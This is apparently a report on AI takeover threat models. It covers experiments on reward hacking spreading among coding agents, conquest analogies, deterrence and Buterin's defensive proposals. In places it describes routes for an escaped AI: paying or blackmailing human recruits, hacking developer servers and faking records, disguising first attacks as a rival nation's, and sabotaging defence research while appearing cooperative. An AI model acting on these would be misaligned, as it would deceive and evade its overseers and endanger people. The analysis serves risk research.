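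*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents on whether agents pick up cheating from each other. Each agent had to write a program that would pass a set of tests, but one test required a wrong answer. An honest agent could fail that test or report it. An agent could also cheat by writing code specially designed to pass it, which the instructions forbade.

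When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In other experiments, agents worked in teams and could open a file of their teammates' earlier submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Catching the cheats helped only partly. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them, nearly always marked as rejected, also cheated.

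Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours and nothing was labelled "accepted". Each network had one agent that Vaid set up to cheat every time and 64 that always submitted honest work. The share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Where the honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached only 12%.

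Every agent in the networks was a copy of the same OpenAI model, so the networks are closer to one supplier's product in many countries than to different national models passing bad behaviour to one another. In Vaid's smaller experiments with other models, seeing an accepted cheat made the other OpenAI models and two small open models more likely to cheat. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. A different model might therefore stop bad behaviour from spreading, but resistance in one setting may not carry over to another. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

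The cheating also faded quickly. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. In a separate experiment, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem later in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference shrank to 39% against 32%. No model's weights changed in these experiments, so the habit depended mostly on what the agent could see at the time. Vaid leaves open whether cheats that enter training data or a shared memory would do lasting damage, which would matter much more for countries.

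None of these agents was trying to seize power. An agent that cheats on a programming test is trying to make the test pass, and the experiments gave it neither a reason nor an opportunity to take anything over. A thousand agents could also all cheat without working together, just as 8.5 million computers crashed in the CrowdStrike outage without any coordination.

To take over a country, AIs would have to pursue a common aim, conceal it for a while and keep the electricity on afterwards. A shared fault is more likely to produce loss of control without a takeover. That could kill many people, but no enemy would hold territory, and recovery might resemble a longer and much worse version of the recovery from the July 2024 outage.

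A shared flaw in the AI's goals is worrying because copies of one misaligned model would all have the same goals. They might recognise the same opportunity and act on it in many countries with little need to communicate. The usual safeguards against bad updates would be less effective. A staged release, which can catch a file that crashes the first thousand computers, would not catch a model that behaves well until it is running everywhere.

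### A country with its own models

A government might hope to repeat China's escape from the outage by training its own AI and running it in its own data centres. This would remove several ways for failures to spread from abroad. No foreign company could alter the country's models overnight, and a flaw in the most popular American model would not automatically be present in the systems used by the government's ministries.

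The main benefit would go to humanity as a whole, because a separate region makes it less likely that every region fails at the same time. The country's own risk would not necessarily fall. In the earlier example, the separate region still had the same 10% chance of losing control as the others, and a country with less money and fewer safety researchers than the leading companies might do worse. Someone looking for a place to move to would still benefit, because there is more likely to be somewhere left to go when regions fail separately, although it may not be the place anyone would have picked beforehand.

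It is also hard for a country to make its AI truly separate. If a government adapts a foreign model with downloadable weights, most of what the model learned still comes from someone else's training. Training a model from scratch would be better, but Kim and colleagues' results suggest that a good one would still share many errors with other good models. A country that wanted its AI to fail differently might have to accept a worse model or train one in a quite different way.

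Multinational companies would still bring in foreign AI, as hotel chains brought CrowdStrike's software into China. China's experience suggests that this is tolerable when the foreign systems check in hotel guests, but it would be less tolerable if they ran the ports.

Being able to manage without a model may matter as much as owning it. Tully and colleagues note that hospitals often prepare poorly for working without their computers, and that medical errors become more likely when they have to. A government whose hospitals, banks and power grid cannot run without AI will hesitate to switch off a model it suspects, whether foreign or domestic.

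In *AI 2027*, China's own model does not save it, because that model is misaligned too. Even if a country's own AI stayed loyal, an AI that had taken over the rest of the world might use the computers there to attack it. The country would then need defences that it could build and run itself. China did not face this danger in the 2024 outage, when nobody used the crashed computers at airlines and hospitals elsewhere to attack countries whose computers still worked.

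## Takeover from a single base, compared with European conquest

An AI might also expand from one secure site instead of taking hold in many countries at once. The AI would then hold the first pocket of territory, and humans' safety would depend on whether they could destroy or contain it before it grew.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, described this route in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). The closest historical parallel is European conquest. Small groups of Europeans began with footholds on distant coasts, and by 1914 Europeans and their descendants ruled most of the world's land. The places they did not rule are the best available evidence on how a human-run country might avoid being taken over by an AI.

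### A foothold without superintelligence

Many takeover stories rely on a superintelligence that invents weapons nobody can resist. Karnofsky argues that AIs about as capable as people could win through numbers, because training an AI takes far more computing than running it. He assumes that training the first human-level AI takes 10³⁰ arithmetical operations and that one copy needs 10¹⁴ operations per second to do a person's work. The computing power that trained the AI could then run it for:

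10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years

The developer could therefore run 300 million copies for a year. That is about 6% of the world's working-age population and more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces. The copies could earn money, rent more computers and work out how to fit more copies on each one. Karnofsky took his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and assumed that such an AI would arrive around 2036. The number of copies would be larger if it arrived later, and presumably smaller if it arrived earlier.

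In Karnofsky's scenario, people could still switch off the servers, so the AIs need what he calls an "AI headquarters", a property where they can safely run servers and factories. To get one, they could recruit humans by paying, deceiving or blackmailing them, or by promising to treat them well after the takeover. The recruits would rent servers and buy land in their own names, so the site would look like any other private business. Alternatively, the AIs could hack their developer's servers and fake the records, so that a data centre that appeared to be doing company work was really working for them. If AIs already operated military drones, they might defend territory openly, or make a deal with a government that would defend it for them.

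Once the headquarters had enough weapons and human allies, governments would hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today. It might be obvious that the AIs there wanted independence and were doing some unethical things, but much less obvious that they planned to take over the world. When the AIs at the headquarters were ready, AIs elsewhere could join them. Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts that people would act on them in time, since revolutions also have warning signs and still break out suddenly.

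Strict limits on AI might not remove the danger. If humans ran very few AIs, a lot of computing power would be available for other purposes. Karnofsky describes this situation with a phrase from the researcher Carl Shulman, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks." A single escaped AI could rent or hack enough of that computing power to start multiplying.

The money and recruits are easy to believe, because human criminals already make money online and rent servers under false names, but the site is harder to believe. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip in 2023, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, enough to run ten of Karnofsky's copies. Running 300 million copies would take 30 million of these chips and around 30 gigawatts of electricity, about what Britain uses on average. Newer chips would need less, but nobody could hide a site anywhere near that size. A hidden site with 10,000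 chips would need only about ten megawatts and could run 100,000 copies. That many copies would make a formidable company or intelligence agency, but they could not yet fight the world's armies.

So the AI either stays in its developer's data centres, where it depends on deceiving the people who run them, or starts elsewhere with a much smaller population and has to grow. If it leaves, it would face the problem Eli Lifland raised about escaped AIs, of being outpaced by AIs still inside the big companies.

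### Whether other countries would destroy the base

The growing AI would have powerful neighbours with good reasons to stop it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then CEO of Scale AI, argue that countries would sabotage any rival's project that seemed close to producing superintelligence. In their view, a rival that controlled its superintelligence could dominate other countries as the conquistadors dominated the Aztecs, while a rival that lost control would leave them in danger from the AI.

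They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes measures ranging from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attacks on data centres. Other governments would have at least as much reason to attack a base that an AI held for itself.

They would have to attack early, however. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares an AI race with a nuclear stand-off in which each side can strike first. A country that does so gains a prize V if it destroys the enemy's arsenal, suffers damage D from retaliation if it fails, and pays a cost I either way. If π is the chance of success, striking first is worthwhile only when the prize exceeds:

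V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Suppose I is 1 and D is 100. If a first strike has a 10% chance of success, the prize must be worth more than 910 to justify it. At 90%, the prize need only be worth about 12. Nuclear powers therefore hide missiles in submarines, which keeps π, the chance of success, low and makes an attack foolish. In the model of the AI race, the winner dominates everyone else so completely that they cannot retaliate, so the threat of retaliation restrains nobody. The remaining option is sabotage before the race is over, as MAIM proposes, but this works only if the other countries notice the danger in time.

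Several critics doubt that MAIM would work. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that countries cannot observe each other's progress as reliably as MAIM requires. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* objects that nobody has defined which step towards superintelligence should trigger an attack, or shown that sabotage would stop the work. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* adds that a country whose project failed might not know whom to blame.

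Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) respond to the debate in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* by restating the central claim that no superpower would do nothing while a rival turned a lead in AI into permanent dominance. On this view, threats of sabotage are likely whatever anyone recommends, so the task is to make them less dangerous. The argument is convincing for a huge government project that foreign spies have watched for years, but less so for a building that seems to belong to an ordinary trading firm.

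An AI's base would also be in some country's territory, and attacking it could mean war with that country. *AI Security Priorities* (July 2026) recommends that the United States commit to specific responses, such as sanctions, if anyone attacks its AI infrastructure. This is a sensible way to protect American companies, but if a misaligned AI had secretly taken over an American data centre and China found out before the US government did, the same commitment would give China a reason not to attack it.

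An attack might come too late to do much good, because an AI can run in several places at once. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that once a rogue AI can copy itself and secure its own computers or energy, sanctions, legal penalties and even military force may lose their effect. Suppose an AI has ten sites, and governments have an independent 90% chance of finding and destroying each one. Their chance of destroying all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The surviving sites might be small, though, and the AI would have to rebuild while governments searched for it.

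The research organisation RAND ran four exercises in which current and former US officials and policy analysts played the president's national security team in a crisis of this kind (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, *Infinite Potential*, 2025). In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and power and water systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks had struck around the world. A week later in the story, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and had begun taking over factories.

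In the first week the players did not know whom to blame. If China had done it, they wanted to mobilise quickly in case China moved against Taiwan. If a rogue AI had done it, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks. They thought it would be very hard to do both. Many said it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to a rogue AI that had spread so far.

Smith and colleagues designed the story so that the AI had already spread, so the exercises provide little evidence about the chances of catching it earlier. They do show why an AI with a single base would benefit from making its first attacks look like another country's work. Rivalry between countries gives several of them a motive to destroy the base, but the AI can also use that rivalry to turn them against each other.

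### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

In 2020, Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* that an AI would not need godlike technology, or more power than the rest of the world combined, to take over. His three examples are from the early sixteenth century, before the scientific and industrial revolutions had given Europe a large technological lead.

| Commander | European force | Opponents | Local help | Disease |
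|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés, Mexico, 1519–21 | About 500 at first, 1,000 at the final assault | The Aztec empire, several million people | 80,000 to 200,000 warriors at the final assault | Smallpox arrived during the war |
| Francisco Pizarro, Peru, from 1532 | 168 at first | The Inca empire, much larger than the Aztec | Inca generals and puppet rulers | An epidemic and a civil war came before the Spanish |
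| Afonso de Albuquerque, Indian Ocean, 1506–13 | Usually about 1,000 | Port cities and empires, some with more cannon | Local troops who fought and garrisoned ports | No part in the outcome |

Cortés and Pizarro each took an emperor hostage and tried to rule through him. Both then depended on allies who had their own quarrels with the empires. At the final assault on the Aztec capital, Spaniards made up at most about 1% of Cortés's army. Many of the rest came from the city of Tlaxcala. The Spanish later broke their treaties with their allies and ruled the whole region.

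In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo described conquest as a diplomatic process. The conqueror persuades people to obey by seeming a better choice than rival claimants and by defeating those rivals one at a time. Each victory brings allies for the next battle. On this model, the size of the initial force matters much less than its ability to keep recruiting, and the opposing sides in an AI takeover might be humans with AI advisers and humans without them.

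This makes pockets of human control less likely to survive. A country trying to stay independent has to worry about its neighbours' grudges as well as the AI's weapons. Some governments would probably see an AI's offer of help as a chance to settle an old dispute, and might realise only later that they had helped it conquer their own countries.

Kokotajlo thinks better technology explains only part of the Europeans' success, because their guns took two minutes to reload and some Spaniards swapped their metal armour for the Aztecs' cloth armour, which was more comfortable and nearly as good. He suspects they also had more experience of conquest, while the people they attacked had never met anyone like them. Atahualpa, the Inca emperor, agreed to meet Pizarro 13 years after Cortés had seized the Aztec emperor in much the same way, apparently without having heard about it. Such ignorance is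 less likely today, because the second country an AI tried to take over would know what had happened to the first, unless the AI had disguised it.

### Disease, and what Afonso did not conquer

The main objection to Kokotajlo's reading came from Matthew Barnett, another writer on AI, who argued in the comments that Europeans conquered the Americas mainly because of disease. The peoples of the Americas had no immunity to smallpox, measles and other Old World diseases, which by some estimates eventually killed 90 to 95% of them. Europeans failed to conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, although many African states had no better technology than the Aztecs. Africans had immunity to the diseases Europeans carried, and historians often cite quinine, a treatment for malaria, as one reason the later conquest succeeded.

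Kokotajlo replied that even a 90% loss of strength would change the odds only tenfold. After allowing for that loss, a small force that could beat an opponent 10,000 times its size could still beat one 1,000 times its size, which would be remarkable. Barnett thought this understated the effect of an epidemic. A society that loses nine people in ten also loses its commanders, harvests and ability to organise, so it may have far less than a tenth of its former strength.

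They also disagreed about the timing. Kokotajlo pointed out that Cortés had seized the emperor and won over the Tlaxcalans before smallpox reached the Aztecs, and he thought the death toll at the time of the conquests was closer to 50%. He briefly added a caveat about "times of chaos & disruption" to his essay, but withdrew it after reading three history books.

Kokotajlo's best evidence against the disease theory is Afonso, who had no epidemic to help him. But Afonso was after ports, and his attack on one of them, Aden, failed in 1513. He took Goa, on the west coast of India, in 1510, and Portugal held it until the Indian army arrived in 1961. In that time Portugal never conquered more than a small part of India. Of the three commanders in Kokotajlo's examples, only the two who arrived with an epidemic brought down empires.

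Three cases are too few to settle the matter, and the British later conquered most of India without the help of an epidemic. Still, Goa shows that a secure foothold does not have to grow into anything larger. Kokotajlo also chose his examples from conquests that succeeded. When someone at the talk asked about conquistadors who had failed, he mentioned perhaps half a dozen to a dozen parties that wandered around the Americas and starved, and said he did not know the full answer for the rest of the world. One large failure was Portugal's invasion of Morocco in 1578, in which the Moroccans destroyed the army and the Portuguese king died.

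Barnett concluded from the argument about disease that people should think harder about AIs engineering pandemics. If he is right about the Americas, a human-run territory with strong borders and a good army could fall as the Inca empire did, with much of its population dead or in disarray before any invader arrived.

### The share of the world that Europeans controlled

Milestone Documents' *Origins and Modes* puts the European share of the world's land at about 35% in 1800 and 85% on the eve of the First World War. Most historians' figures for 1914 are close to 84%. Daviddarling.info's *imperialism in the 19th century* notes that the 1914 total includes former colonies in the Americas, so it counts the United States and Brazil, which Europe no longer governed. By 1800 Europeans claimed about half of the planet, according to The Montreal Review's *Why Did Europe Conquer the World*, but they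 held much less.

Europeans thus took about three centuries to reach the first 35% and little more than one century to add nearly 50 points. Africa shows the change most clearly. CCCOnline's *The Scramble for Africa* describes European holdings in Africa in 1850 as small coastal territories, many of them little more than trading posts, with Algeria and South Africa as the largest. By 1914 Europeans ruled nearly the whole continent. An African king in 1850 could reasonably have concluded from the previous 350 years that Europeans wanted ports and could not hold the interior, but he would have been wrong about the next 50.

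The economic historian Philip Hoffman attributes the Europeans' advantage to a long tournament. In Caltech Magazine's *The Power of Gunpowder* (2016), he argues that gunpowder weapons improved fastest where rulers fought often, spent huge sums on war and could copy each other's advances, as they did in Europe's small neighbouring states. AI companies are in a similar tournament, and countries outside it may be falling behind even when nobody threatens them.

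### Who stayed out

Hoffman names only China, Japan and the Ottoman Empire as having escaped colonisation by 1914, and China and the Ottomans had lost much territory and independence by then. Ethiopia and Siam also escaped, and some smaller peoples held out for long periods inside lands that Europeans claimed. These states and peoples held out in different ways, some of which would work better against an AI than others.

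Japan copied the technology. American warships forced it to open its ports in 1854, and it signed humiliating trade treaties. After 1868 a new government hired foreign experts, sent students abroad, conscripted an army and bought a modern navy. Japan defeated China in 1895 and Russia in 1905, and by then it was taking colonies. This took about forty years, and it worked because Europeans and Americans were willing to sell Japan ships and teach its engineers. Most of the battleships that beat the Russians came from British yards.

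A modern country might follow Japan's example by buying or building advanced AI. But unlike a battleship, an AI could have goals of its own, and a government that armed itself with a misaligned model would be bringing in the very danger it wanted to defend against. It would therefore need honest suppliers and a safe product.

Ethiopia imported weapons without building an industry to make them. Emperor Menelik II bought rifles and artillery from several European countries, including Italy, which then tried to make Ethiopia a protectorate. At Adwa in 1896 an Ethiopian army of roughly 100,000, many of them with modern rifles, destroyed an Italian force of fewer than 20,000. Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence that year. Forty years later Italy invaded again with aircraft and poison gas and conquered the country, after an international arms embargo had hurt Ethiopia far more than Italy,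 which made its own weapons. British and Ethiopian forces drove the Italians out in 1941.

The victory at Adwa therefore gave Ethiopia four more decades of independence, which is a long time in a person's life and worth fighting for. It did not make Ethiopia safe, because it depended on the technology gap being small enough to close with imports. A later section discusses how quickly that gap would widen against an AI.

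Siam, now Thailand, survived partly because it lay between British Burma and French Indochina. Both empires preferred a weak neighbour to a border with each other, and in 1896 they agreed to respect the independence of Siam's central river basin. Siam's kings also modernised the government and, when they had to, gave up Laos and western Cambodia to France and four Malay states to Britain.

Two rival AIs might have the same preference. A human-run country between them could then survive as long as they distrusted each other. If they merged or made a lasting peace, as the American and Chinese AIs do in *AI 2027*, the country would lose its value as a buffer.

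For most of their history, the Mapuche of southern Chile had no foreign suppliers and no friendly neighbor that rivaled Spain. They adopted the Spaniards' horses and learned to fight their cavalry. In 1598 they killed the Spanish governor, and within a few years they had forced the Spanish to abandon every town on the mainland south of the Biobío river. Spain negotiated with them over that frontier in 1641. They stayed independent until Chile, with repeating rifles, railways and the telegraph, finished occupying their land in 1883.

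The Mapuche succeeded partly because they had no emperor. Cortés and Pizarro could each give orders to millions by seizing one ruler, but capturing a Mapuche chief didn't give the Spanish control over the other chiefs. This may be the most useful precedent on the list for people who fear AI, because a government that an AI can control by persuading, blackmailing or impersonating a few officials has the same weakness as the Inca empire. A country could spread out its authority without any advanced technology. This would slow its decisions, and the Mapuche's eventual defeat suggests that it would still need weapons comparable to its enemy's.

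Terrain protected many other people. In *The Art of Not Being Governed* (2009), the political scientist James Scott describes the highlands that run from Vietnam to north-eastern India, home to about 100 million people. On his account, many of their ancestors had fled the kingdoms in the valleys to escape taxes, conscription and slavery. Sending an army uphill cost a kingdom more than the army could bring back. The hill people also moved often, grew root crops that tax collectors could not easily find or seize, and avoided forming hierarchies that a king could take over.

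Some historians think Scott exaggerates how deliberate this was, and that people lived in the hills for many ordinary reasons. He says his account does not apply much after the Second World War, when roads, aircraft and modern communications let governments reach the highlands. Drones can easily cross ridges, so hills alone would protect people less from an AI than they did from Burmese kings.

North Sentinel Island, in the Bay of Bengal, is a different kind of exception. Perhaps a hundred people live there. They have bows and spears and have killed outsiders who landed, but they could not stop the Indian navy. India's policy is to leave them alone and forbid anyone to approach, so they live on what this report calls a reserve.

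### Where the comparison fails

European expansion took more than four centuries, which gave Japan time to learn and the Mapuche ten generations of independence. Ships took months to carry soldiers across an ocean, and a new governor had to learn the country when he arrived. An AI can send a copy of itself in seconds, and the copy arrives with all the experience of the original. But the AI still has to build robots, power stations and weapons, so how much warning humans elsewhere get depends mainly on how fast its industry grows.

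Empires also needed the people they conquered, and an empire that killed its workers lost its income. The Spanish at first left many local rulers in place and took over the existing systems of tribute and forced labour. The historian Philip Curtin's *The World and the West* distinguishes "true empires", such as India and Nigeria, from colonies where settlers exceeded about 5% of the population. A few thousand officials could govern India only because a great many Indians worked for them.

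An AI might need human workers at first, which would give people bargaining power. Once robots could do the work, the AI would have no economic reason to keep anyone alive or to leave local rulers in charge. It would also lose one of a conqueror's usual motives, which is to tax the population. Whether it then ignored a territory or cleared it of people would depend on how much it wanted the land.

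This difference also affects how easily lost territory can be regained. Most of Asia and Africa regained independence within about 30 years of the end of the Second World War. Their peoples had remained the majority, staffed much of the administration and served in the colonial armies, so they could take over when the empires weakened. In the United States and Australia, settlers had replaced most of the original population, which has never regained control. Robots that do all the work are more like settlers than like a small class of officials, so a country that an AI had filled with robots would probably be much harder to win back than India was.

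Finally, the European empires never merged into one. In the discussion after Kokotajlo's talk, one commenter noted that the largest premodern empires seemed to stop growing at roughly 60 million people, and that the Mongols, who went well beyond this, split within a generation. Distance slowed their messages, and generals and heirs fought over the spoils. Copies of one AI would have much less trouble with slow messages and might never fight over power, although copies that worked apart for years might develop different aims.

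European rivalry greatly helped the countries that stayed independent. It gave Siam its treaty and let Menelik buy rifles from sellers who were happy to see Italy fail. Karnofsky doubts that a balance of power among AIs would help humans in the same way, because if the AIs cooperate, the outcome depends on their total strength compared with humanity's. A country facing a single AI, or several that kept their agreements with each other, would have no rival power to sell it weapons. It would have to rely on defences it could make at home or get from other humans.

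## Vitalik Buterin's case for regions that defend themselves

A country's own defences are useful only if the AI outside cannot overpower them. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) argues that they might well hold. He thinks *AI 2027* makes takeover look easy by assuming that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly as they are now.

The technology in the scenario would allow much better defences. Medicine has cured cancer and ageing by 2029, and microscopic robots are emerging by 2030. Buterin argues that if the strongest AI can cover the fields with factories and solar panels by then, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and filters in people's buildings. He expects superhuman AI later than 2027, but he does not try to settle when it will arrive or whether it will be dangerous by default. He and Kokotajlo agree that more time would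 give people more opportunity to build defences.

### Protection against engineered disease

In the race ending, most people die from engineered diseases that spread unnoticed. Buterin proposes making such an attack much harder, mainly with measures that work in the background. Ventilation, filters and ultraviolet light would clean indoor air. With automatic tests, people would learn within hours that they were infected. The tests would also detect unfamiliar viruses in the environment, giving early warning of new diseases. Better ways of strengthening the immune system, simple enough to manufacture locally, would protect people who breathed in a virus anyway.

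An outbreak dies out when each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. Buterin's rough estimate of how far his measures would cut that number is:

4 (cleaner air) × 3 (infected people isolating at once) × 1.5 (stronger immunity) = 18

Buterin puts the reduction in transmission at 10- to 20-fold and says this would stop even measles. In a population without immunity, a person with measles typically infects 12 to 18 others. An 18-fold reduction would bring that to one or fewer, but a 10-fold reduction would leave it at 1.2 to 1.8, so measles would keep spreading. His claim therefore holds only in the upper part of his range, although he thinks much larger reductions are possible in theory.

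The multiplication also assumes that the measures reach everyone. If each covered only a random half of the occasions on which people infect each other, the three factors would shrink to 1.6, 1.5 and 1.2, and the total to about 2.9. Wide coverage is easier for a single well-organised country than for the world as a whole, since the country can equip its own schools and offices without waiting for others. It could also justify the cost to voters by pointing to the flu it prevented, without having to convince them that AI might take over.

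Buterin concedes that these measures would not stop killer drones the size of mosquitoes, which appear in the scenario from 2029, and that a biological war with an AI would still be extremely dangerous. In the LessWrong discussion of Buterin's post, Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, objected more broadly that a superintelligence would probably find a better method of attack than any people can think of, so blocking the known ones may not help much. Another commenter, Viliam, guessed that fewer than 1% of people would prepare, and expected the AI to attack in several ways at once.

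### Whether a partial failure would deter an AI

Buterin thinks the defences might deter an AI even if they could not defeat it. An AI that already holds a powerful position has a lot to lose, so it might not attack if there were a high chance that the attack would fail even partly.

How well this works depends on what a failed attack would cost the AI. Suppose that complete control is worth 1 to it and that its present position is worth 0.95. A successful attack, with probability p, gives it 1, and a failed attack leaves it with F. Attacking pays only if:

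p + (1 − p)F > 0.95

For illustration, if the survivors could do enough damage to reduce F to 0.5, the AI would have to be more than 90% sure of success. If they could do very little and F were 0.9, it would need only 50%. Air filters help by lowering p, but a region also needs a way to hurt the AI after an attack.

Survivors in *AI 2027* would have hardly any military power, because Consensus-1 commands the robot armies of both superpowers. Kokotajlo's point about France also applies here, since preventing a single decisive strike would not stop Consensus-1 from winning the war that followed.

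### Local police, secure computers and independent news

According to Buterin, defences that protect more than a few hobbyists depend on three preconditions:

1. Local authorities, whether human or AI, run physical security, and they are not all puppets of the leading AI.
2. The leading AI cannot hack every other region's defences and disable them immediately.
3. The leading AI does not control information so completely that nobody wants to do the work of defending themselves.

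Buterin thinks the outcome for physical security depends on choices governments make over the next few years. Some police forces already have strong national command, while others are local. Governments might all come to rely on Palantir, an American company that sells data-analysis software to police and armies, or they might combine open-source technology with locally developed systems.

Lukas Finnveden replied that even if America's police forces used many different AIs, together they could not match its AI-run military. He thought the military itself might buy from several companies, so that different units ran different systems. Kokotajlo agreed that the United States could build a military that would still work if OpenBrain's AIs were found to be misaligned. In the story it does not, because this would slow it down in its race with China, its leaders already believe the AIs are safe,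 and the AIs are better at lobbying than anyone else. A smaller country that is not racing China would have less reason to take the same risk, though it would also have far less money for alternatives.

Buterin acknowledges that he is more optimistic about defending against hacking than most security experts. If only attackers have a good bug finder, they will find plenty of bugs. But once everyone has one, developers can run it before they release a program and fix what it finds. They can also use formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. Buterin supports this with a chart of falling bug rates that he got from an AI research tool, which is weak evidence.

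His better argument uses the scenario's own assumptions. *AI 2027* describes 100 million superintelligent copies thinking at 2,400 times human speed. He argues that if they could not write secure code for the few systems that keep people alive, superintelligence would be much less powerful than the scenario claims. He still expects bugs in software that nobody's safety depends on, and wherever people find it hard to specify what they want. He also wants chips that people can check for tampering, since secure software is little use on a chip that an enemy has altered.

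Buterin hopes a more fragmented internet would help people resist manipulation, as would AI assistants that run on users' own devices and act in users' interests. A Taiwanese phone app already checks messages for suspicious links and rumours. Giving everyone a good assistant in time would be very hard, so he would settle for giving one to the politicians, civil servants and company staff who make the most important decisions.

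Kokotajlo asked where these assistants would come from. In the scenario, no other company has a trustworthy AI nearly as capable as OpenBrain's. DeepCent's might be capable enough, but it is misaligned, and American leaders would hardly trust a Chinese adviser anyway. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the danger of superintelligence, objected that defensive AI does not appear just because people need it. He pointed out that chatbots had already drawn some users into delusions, and that nobody had built an AI to talk them out. A government that feared an attack would have a stronger motive to build defensive AI than a chatbot company, but it would still have to act before the danger was obvious.

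### Who would build the defences

This problem affects far more than personal assistants. In the race ending, humans never learn how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so nearly all the new technology of 2028 and 2029 comes from AIs working towards misaligned goals. Kokotajlo expects that these AIs would sabotage any defence that threatened their plans. Demski likewise argued that colluding AIs could produce a poor version of a crucial defence, or none at all.

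Demski doubted that having hundreds of leading companies instead of a handful would solve this, because they would all train their AIs with similar methods and data. Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies share errors, which makes this a serious worry.

Tom Davidson thought people might catch the sabotage. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and ask human experts for their own 50. If the experts listed an excellent project that the AI had missed, this would be some evidence that the AI was holding back, and the company could train it not to.

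Kokotajlo answered by comparing the AI to OpenAI. If outside experts listed the ten best things OpenAI could do to avoid gaining unaccountable power, he thought it quite plausible that the company would be doing none of them, yet this had not convinced the public that it was malicious. A misaligned AI could similarly make a show of funding many defence projects while leaving out the ones that would work. Some employees would conclude that the AI was evil, but they would not persuade enough of their colleagues.

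Finnveden replied that OpenAI would respond to strong pressure from the government and most of society, and that an AI company whose whole staff wanted these defences would have similarly strong leverage over its AI. Kokotajlo conceded that this would differ from the case he had imagined, in which the leaders trusted the AI and a few junior employees were worried.

The argument matters more for some defences than for others. An engineer can test an air filter by measuring the air that comes out of it, whoever designed it. Nobody has a comparable test for whether the AI controlling a country's drones has a hidden loyalty. A region could therefore take simple equipment from an untrusted supplier if it tested the equipment, but it would have to be much more careful about anything that makes decisions.

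### How far behind a defender could afford to be

If a company built a trustworthy AI but finished second, Kokotajlo thinks a lag of six months would probably be fatal, because the stronger AI would think of an attack that the trustworthy one had missed or find a way to undermine its defences. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader even while AI was rapidly improving itself. But he expects that the extra work of making an AI trustworthy would by itself delay a company by more than three months.

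Davidson thought a six-month lag would be fine, because an AI would need years to build the physical infrastructure for a takeover. If he is right, people should be much happier about a world in which only one company makes a trustworthy AI, and they have a reason to oppose merging all the leading projects into one.

Who is right depends partly on how fast industry grows. If the leading AI's robot output doubles every year, a six-month head start gives it about 1.4 times as many robots as its rival. If output doubles every two months, the same head start gives it eight times as many. Davidson's argument is also weaker for hacking and persuasion, which need little construction. The defenders' own filters and sensors would take time to install too.

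In late 2026, the leading American AI companies seemed to have similar ability in at least one skill that matters to defenders, finding security flaws. In the cases described below, OpenAI's and Google's AI found the same software flaws in the same month, and OpenAI and Anthropic separately found weaknesses in the encryption that protects the internet.

If they are as close in other skills, this is the kind of race Kokotajlo said would make him more hopeful. But all three companies are American, and most countries can use their models only as long as the companies, and perhaps the US government, allow it. A country that wanted to be sure of keeping its AI would need an open-weight model, which it could download and run on its own computers. The best open-weight models are Chinese and are some months behind the American models.

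The real gap is larger than the gap between public models, because the leading companies have stronger models they have not released. The gap would also matter more once AI was doing most AI research, because six months of progress would then be much larger than it was in 2026. Even if two AIs were equally strong, both might be misaligned.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Events in late 2026 partly test Buterin's claim that software security will come to favour defence. About 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. In August two security companies, Calif and Wiz, separately used AI to find a pair of flaws in it that could let a stranger take control of a web server. According to PHP's *News Archive* (2026), the flaws put every installation that answers web requests at risk.

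PHP's maintainers planned a coordinated announcement, but details leaked and they rushed out the fix on 21 October. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reports that London's Metropolitan Police, Dutch government services and parts of Wikipedia went offline as a precaution. So did the website where Australia's cyber agency had published advice about the flaws. Attackers made millions of attempts, but about three weeks later there were only a handful of confirmed break-ins.

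In *PHP vulnerabilities*, Lee calls this the most significant victory for defenders so far in the age of AI hacking. The flaws had existed for more than a decade, and defenders had about two months to prepare a fix before the flaws became public. Wiz said that one of its researchers had done in a week what would have taken a world-class team months. Formal verification is also becoming practical. According to Sundararajan's *Black October*, Anthropic applied it to more than 100 open-source libraries and found bugs that had survived for years, despite trillions of test runs. This fits Buterin's prediction that developers with good enough tools will find the bugs first.

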